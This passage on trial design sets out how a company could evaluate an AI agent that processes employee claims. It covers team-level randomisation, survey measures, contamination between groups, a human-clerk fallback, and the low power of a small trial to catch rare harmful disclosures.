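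Adding teams helps much more than enlarging them. Forty teams of 10 would give about as much information as 211 independent people, but 20 teams of 20 would give only about as much as 138. With 20 teams and this correlation, the effective number stays below 200 however large the teams are. A company with few teams can gain some precision by surveying everyone before the trial and comparing how much each team changes.

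The company should decide in advance what to measure and when. It could count late answers and complaints. It could also ask employees in a confidential survey whether they felt respected, whether they could get a decision changed, and whether they still ask colleagues for help. Surveys after one, three and six months would show whether an early effect lasts or was only a reaction to something new. The researchers who run the survey should not show managers individual answers, or employees will be careful about what they write.

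A manager who approves claims for two teams may carry habits from one to the other, so the company should assign both teams to the same trial group. If the company switches to a new language model after three months, the trial will average the effects of two different agents. Employees can't easily refuse to take part when their pay is involved, so they need a way to reach a clerk at any time. The company should record how often each team uses this option, since constant requests for a clerk may point to a problem with the agent.

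A trial of this size also provides little evidence about rare harms. If each person makes one claim a month, the agent will handle about 600 claims in six months. A serious disclosure that happens on average once in 2,000 claims has a 74 percent chance of not occurring during the trial. The company can instead look for such failures in a simulation, where it can repeatedly stage the circumstances that might cause them.
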